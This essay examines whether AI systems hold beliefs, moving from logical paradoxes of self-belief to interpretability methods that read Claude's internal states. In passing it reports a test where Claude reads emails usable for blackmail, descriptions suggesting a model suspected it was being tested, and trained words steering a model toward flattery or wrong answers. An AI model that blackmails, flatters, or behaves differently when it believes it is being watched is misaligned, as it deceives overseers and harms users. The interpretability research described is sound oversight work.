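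McCarthy knew of Montague's result and suggested restricting the language in which observers ascribe beliefs so that it can't express the paradoxical sentences. Observers have good reason to do this. Suppose S says that a chatbot doesn't believe S, and the chatbot says of S, "I don't believe it". The chatbot has then asserted S. Under the rule that a machine believes what it asserts, the observer must ascribe belief in S to the chatbot, which makes the chatbot's statement false.

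Later logicians kept the sentences in the language but limited which ones the axioms cover. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that Montague's and Thomason's assumptions are consistent if they apply only to sentences in which the belief predicate attaches to the name of a particular sentence. That restriction excludes sentences like "Some of my beliefs are false", which made the predicate worth having. Bolander's *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* proves that the axioms can consistently cover some of these sentences, such as "There is something about love that I know". The proof doesn't extend to "There is something about love that I don't know", because a sentence of that form could refer to itself if another description replaced "about love".

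Going back to operators does not fully solve the problem. Perlis shows in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that operators are no safer than predicates if the language gives them the same means of self-reference. Saying that agents believe propositions (the claims that sentences express) rather than sentences does not necessarily help either. Caie constructs a sentence which denies that an agent believes the proposition the sentence expresses, and derives a contradiction from consistency and introspection without using closure. However, *LogA B* presents a logic that has terms for propositions and avoids paradox, so the risk of paradox depends largely on which propositions the language can name.

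Agents can refer to themselves through one another, so banning "this sentence" and "I" wouldn't be enough to prevent paradoxes either. In the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox, Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Asking whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong leads to a contradiction. Holliday and Pacuit connect this puzzle with the paradox about knowledge behind Montague's result.

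A more radical option is to change the logic. The proof assumes that the agent either believes S or doesn't, and some logicians reject that principle for sentences such as "This sentence is not true". Caie argues that they should be willing to reject it for statements about beliefs too.

Giving up full introspection is much easier for real systems, since none of them has it. The paradoxes matter more to designers of programs that reason by formal logic. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so a single paradoxical sentence could make all of a program's beliefs useless.

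### Does having a belief require the concept of belief?

The ordinary thermostat seems to show that a system can have first-order beliefs without second-order ones. The philosopher Donald Davidson rejected this possibility in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982). He argued that nobody can have beliefs without having the concept of belief, because a believer has to understand that it might be mistaken. Someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised. On Davidson's account, this surprise requires being aware that their belief was false.

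Animals are the obvious counterexample. A dog that digs where it buried a bone, finds nothing and starts to dig nearby behaves as if it had a false belief and then corrected it. We can explain this by saying that the dog believed the bone was there and then believed it wasn't. Adding a third belief, that its earlier belief was false, explains nothing more. Davidson could reply that the dog isn't surprised in the relevant sense, but then he would need some other reason to think that belief requires that kind of surprise.

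Infants raise the same problem. In the first months of life, they look longer at events that seem impossible, such as an object apparently passing through a solid barrier, but are still years away from passing the false-belief task. A defender of Davidson could point to a 2005 study by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, which suggested that 15-month-olds already expect people to act on false beliefs. Attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results, and even if the findings are right, they don't cover younger infants.

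Davidson's argument shows that recognising a mistake as one's own requires a concept of belief. It is less convincing that making or correcting a mistake requires one, since the dog seems able to do both without it. If Davidson were right, though, evidence that a language model has no concept of belief would count against its having any beliefs, including the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

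### What English lets a model say

It is much easier to mistake an observer's sentence about a language model for the model's own than to make the same mistake with a thermostat, because the model writes in the language that observers use to describe it. In English, a model can put "I believe" in front of a sentence any number of times, and it can use phrases such as "everything I believe" and "this sentence". It can even write "I do not believe this sentence" and keep working, because its output doesn't depend on its having closed, consistent beliefs and full introspection.

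An engineer could attach a loudspeaker to the original thermostat and have it play "I believe that I believe the room is too hot" whenever it turns off the heat. The recording would be a grammatical report of a second-order belief, but the machine would still have only its one state. The thermostat with the monitor has the second state but has no way to report it.

To find out which of these a model resembles, researchers would have to look for a state like the monitor. This state would have to change when they altered the model's belief about Canberra, but stay the same when they gave the model new information about Canberra that left the belief unchanged. It would also have to be able to misrepresent the belief, and it would have to explain something about the model's behaviour that the belief doesn't.

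## What if a model's internal states have no words?

McCarthy pictured a mind, human or machine, as a huge private network. Each node refers to other nodes, and a thought is a node that is briefly active. Its meaning depends on the nodes it refers to, which depend on others in turn. To communicate the thought in full, a speaker would have to convey everything reachable from that node, usually a lifetime of experience, and the listener would still have to find equivalents in a different network. People therefore translate their thoughts into a public language, in which some of the nodes have words attached.

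McCarthy thought this translation was always approximate, in a sense that nobody had yet defined. It is often easy, because people take much of their private networks from the public language. It is harder for things people seldom put into words, such as a friend's face, which most of us can recognise but couldn't describe well enough for a stranger to pick out. An observer who ascribes thoughts to someone else has the same problem, since no single sentence can contain the whole network.

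Language models learn mostly from text, but they can still have internal states that people have no words for, because training keeps whatever helps them predict text. For instance, a model that writes in lines of even width has to keep track of how full the current line is, which human writers do without commenting on it.

### Finding the states a model can put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for verbalizable states in Anthropic's Claude models. They call a state verbalizable if it tends to make the model say a certain word in a suitable context, even if the model isn't about to say it now.

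Their tool is the Jacobian lens. Suppose researchers slightly change the activations at one token in a middle layer. The change passes through the later layers and shifts the final activations at that token and at every token after it. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, showing how much each number in the middle layer affects each number in the final one. The effects in any one prompt depend partly on what that prompt is about, so the researchers averaged the tables over many tokens in 1,000 prompts:

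J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. To read a particular set of activations, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

The function "norm" rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked tokens are the ones these activations would make the model most likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts.

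Averaging over prompts helps show which activations are better signs of a general readiness to output "spider". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that raising one activation adds 4 to the score for "spider" in a prompt about webs and 2 in each of three other prompts, an average of 2.5. Raising a second activation also adds 4 in the web prompt but nothing in the other three, an average of 1, so the first activation is the better sign.

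The lens gives one pattern of activations for each token in the vocabulary, and about 25 of these patterns are typically active at once. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations at any layer. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens produces mostly noise, and in the last few layers it shows little more than the next word.

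### Swapping and deleting words in the J-space

The words found in a model's internal states could be a by-product of its computation that the model doesn't use. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the patterns for two words and left everything else unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". "Spider" appears in the J-space before the model answers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6". On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

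*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary of the research, describes replacing "France" with "China" in a model's internal states as it processed four prompts. The same replacement changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They failed most often where the original word had been only weakly present, especially with numbers.

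To test whether any representation of spiders would have worked as well, even one not tied to a word, the researchers split the model's full pattern for a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, and they tried to change its choice using each part at equal strength. The inside part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. When they held the relevant J-space contents fixed, that 5% fell to zero. So the model's reports in this task depend on a small part of what it represents about a concept.

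In another experiment, the researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens patterns at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to nearly zero, and its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less if it wrote out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

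Gurnee and colleagues say they have no way to predict whether a given task will need the J-space. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve it, yet the model's score on open trivia questions fell sharply too.

### The count that moves into words

An experiment on line length shows what can happen outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages broken into lines of regular width and set it three tasks. They swapped any count in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties. The table gives the results for one of their 11 passages.

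| Task | Number words in the J-space | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line in about the right place | No change |
| Say how long the lines are | At 20 tokens | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 tokens | "F" | "S" |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were no number words to swap. The model still broke its lines correctly, so it must have represented their length in some other form. A similar experiment with language avoids this problem, because "Spanish" appeared in the model's J-space when it read a Spanish passage, whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model say the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish.

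A state can therefore be outside the J-space and still have a name. The model could say "46" if asked. Much of the activity outside the J-space may be like this, and some of it may have no words, but the lens can't distinguish the two. The lens would also miss anything that the model could put into words but that the averaging failed to pick up.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the line count to blindsight, in which people with certain brain damage can guess where an object is while reporting that they see nothing. On some theories of consciousness, these people lack a representation of their own seeing. The researchers consider it unclear whether a count in the J-space is such a higher-order state, and so a belief about a belief. They point out that the J-space seems to copy the count into verbal form instead of referring to the state that holds it. A second copy of "46" is still about the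 line, so it would not be a belief about a belief.

Other words in the J-space are more suggestive. The researchers told the model to copy a sentence without thinking about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept nearly always appeared in the J-space anyway, and "damn" appeared alongside it somewhere in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model. When the instruction was to think about the concept, "damn" appeared in neither model's J-space. The word could be a reaction to the model's failure to suppress the concept, which would require the model to represent what it was thinking. But the instruction alone might produce "damn", and the model almost never suppressed the concept, so there were few successes to compare with the failures.

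### Words are not yet claims

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", "photosynthesis" as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader has to combine. An idea with no short name might appear as several loosely related words, or as nothing recognisable.

Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. For one, the "template lens", they had Claude write passages that each of about 12,700 common words would naturally complete, without using the word itself. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at the end of its passages and subtracted what was common to all the words. The resulting patterns extend the Jacobian lens from single tokens to longer words such as "photosynthesis". Replacing the pattern for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan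 Lake* from Russian to German. However, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

The "oracle lens" needs no such list. It trains a model to propose short phrases whose patterns add up to the activations. In a test where Claude reads emails that it could use for blackmail, the oracle lens produced "personal leverage over him", while the original lens showed only "black". The phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in the activations, after an adjustment that gives common and rare patterns equal weight.

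A more basic limitation is that a list of words doesn't contain any claims. Chalmers raised this problem about "kill" and "humans". The phrases from the oracle lens partly solve it.

### Is the workspace really verbal?

The researchers took the term "workspace" from a theory of human consciousness. On this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small store that they can all read. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses, opens with one by two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory. They call the finding a landmark because it gives researchers a testable version of the theory with a known mechanism. They also say that, like the store in their theory, the J-space is small and its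 contents can be reported and used for many purposes.

They also had doubts, two of which led to new experiments. The first was that in people, a faint image either enters awareness or doesn't, with little in between, and the first draft of the research hadn't shown anything similar. Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations settled on one country or the other. The second doubt was that 25 active words is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. The figure of 25 seems to come from clusters of related words.

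One remaining difference is that the brain keeps a thought going by passing signals back and forth, whereas a model's computation for each token runs in one direction. Dehaene and colleagues also recall earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. People can be similarly wrong about how they think. In the collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating some of the findings on an open model.

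Human awareness includes images and planned movements as well as words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model's workspace may be verbal because the model only produces words. But they searched for the workspace with a tool that finds only patterns tied to words, so they could hardly have found a wordless one. They did find that these patterns also do much of the model's silent reasoning, which the method doesn't guarantee. It is still unknown whether wordless patterns do this too. The researchers predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace, which someone could test.

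### Translating activations into paragraphs

Another approach is to translate the whole activation, whatever it contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with two models made from copies of the one under study. The first receives a set of activations in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt activations close to the originals:

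score = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

The score is 0 for always guessing the average activations and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Before this training, the researchers taught the first model to imitate Claude's summaries of what a model reading the text would be "thinking about". The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 at that stage, and the later training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

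This quantifies McCarthy's idea of an approximate translation. A score of 0.7 leaves out 30% of the variance, but variance doesn't measure importance. The J-space part of a concept held only 6 to 7% of the variance, yet it controlled what the model reported. The missing 30% could be trivial, or it could guide the model's next decision.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the description, because the two models could develop a private code. In early runs without the imitation stage, some descriptions became gibberish while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

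They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's output would change to match. In the rhyme about the carrot and "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit before Claude Opus 4.6 had begun the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, rebuilt the activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

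Some descriptions led to discoveries the researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested the model took the user to be a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

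But the descriptions often contain invented details. For example, a description for a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too unreliable for checking individual claims.

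Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading it, but a claim about what the model believes is harder to check, because the model describing the activations might infer something from them that the model under study never worked out. The researchers tested one such claim, that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, by rewriting test questions to look more like ordinary requests. In all 11 sets of questions, the descriptions mentioned a test equally often or less often after the change, though several differences were small. This supports using the descriptions to compare situations, but it doesn't show how strongly the model suspected a test in any one of them.

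### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers might give it the activations from a conversation and ask, "What language is this text in?" They train it on cases where they know the answer. In one dataset, an instruction makes an assistant bring up paradoxes about quantum mechanics, and the oracle has to predict from the activations how the assistant will engage the user.

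The name comes from *Activation Oracles* (2025) by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who found that oracles answered better if they were also trained to reconstruct the text that the activations came from. Their oracles could sometimes recover facts that a model had learned in further training, even though those facts weren't in the text it was reading. Such tests give clear results when researchers know the answer, but they are less informative about questions such as "Does the model believe it is being tested?", where nobody can supply the right answer for training or checking.

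A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles and found that simply rewording the questions changed the oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a question on electronic locks, confidently explained that the answer was about making a brand name memorable. The researchers had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, so others may be more reliable. Still, a description written without a question has an advantage as evidence, because if it mentions Russian, the idea can't have come from the wording of a question.

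| Method | What it gives | Main check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | A list of tokens | Swap two tokens and see whether the answer follows | It misses longer names and how the words fit together |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs | Rebuild the activations from the text | It adds details that aren't there |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | Ask questions with known answers | It can build an answer around a cue in the question |

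All three methods express a model's states in words people already have. If none of those words fits a state, the methods will return the closest ones, often without any sign that the match is poor.

### Coining a word for the model's concept

People often invent words, such as "doomscrolling", for new concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed doing the same for concepts that people and models don't share. A new word could give a model a concept that people find useful, or give people a name for one that the model already uses.

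A follow-up by Hewitt, Kim and colleagues, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), describes how to train a new word. The researchers add a new token to the model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers. They collect responses that show the concept, pair them with prompts that contain the new word, and adjust those numbers until the word makes the model respond in that way. They change nothing else in the model, so it behaves as before whenever the word is absent. Words trained this way could control how long a response was, how flattering it was, and whether its answers were wrong.

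The researchers then asked the model what each word meant. It defined the word for wrong answers as a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. The researchers checked an explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether it had the same effect on the model's responses.

Some explanations passed this test even though they made little sense to people. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to the concept but affect the model in much the same way. An explanation can therefore pass this test by working perfectly on the model and still mislead its readers. The synonyms also suggest that a familiar English word can have uses inside a model that it doesn't have for us.

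These experiments show that a new word can stand for a concept and that a model can partly explain it, but the concepts, such as flattery and length, already had names. A harder test of the proposal would be to find a state inside a model first and then coin a word for it.

### Three descriptions of one state

Suppose a model keeps its lines under 50 characters, and a developer finds an internal state whose value rises as each line gets longer. Changing the state moves the line breaks, but no number words appear in the J-space while the model writes. Here are three ways to describe the state, using invented figures.

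The developer could give the nearest English sentence and state its error. If lines where the state has a certain value average 46 characters in a sample of 1,000 lines, and 90% of them are within 3 characters of that average, the developer can write, "The model believes that the line is about 46 characters long, to within 3 characters in 90% of cases." This translation can also be wrong about how the model uses the state. A person with that belief would also agree that 40 more characters won't fit and that the line is longer than 30 characters. If the state affects only line breaks, the sentence implies too much, and the developer should add that the model uses the belief only for line breaks. That may change if someone asks about the length, as it did in Claude.

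Now suppose the errors have a pattern. The state is higher when the next word is long, and higher again at the end of a clause, because lines in the training text often ended there. English has no word for this mixture, so the developer coins one, "brimmed", and trains it on lines where the state is high. If the model explains "brimmed" as "nearly full", the developer can test whether "nearly full" produces the same line breaks. If it does, the new word may be unnecessary; otherwise, the developer can keep "brimmed" and explain it with examples. The developer would also want to check that the word acts through the original state, since a model might produce the same lines in another way.

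The definition of "brimmed" has to be about lines. If the word meant only "whatever makes this state high", the model could never be wrong about whether a line was brimmed, and a state that can't be wrong is not a belief. The developer could instead define it by the length of the line, the next word and the position in the clause. If a stray formatting code then raised the state on a short line, the model would falsely believe that the line was brimmed.

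If the developer finds no such definition, it is safer to write, "When this state is high, the model is more likely to break the line," and leave belief out. That description is enough to predict line breaks and to move them, but it can't explain some faults. Suppose a tab takes up the space of eight characters but raises the state only as much as one character does, so lines with tabs come out too wide. With the functional description, we can say that the state was low when the line should have ended. With the description that uses belief, we can explain the fault by saying that the model believed the line was shorter than it was. McCarthy's test of usefulness would favour ascribing the belief here.

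None of these descriptions gives the model a belief about its own state. To look for such a belief, the developer would have to change the state without changing the text, then ask whether the model had been treating the line as brimmed. Without the new word, the model might be unable to answer yes and mean the right thing by it.
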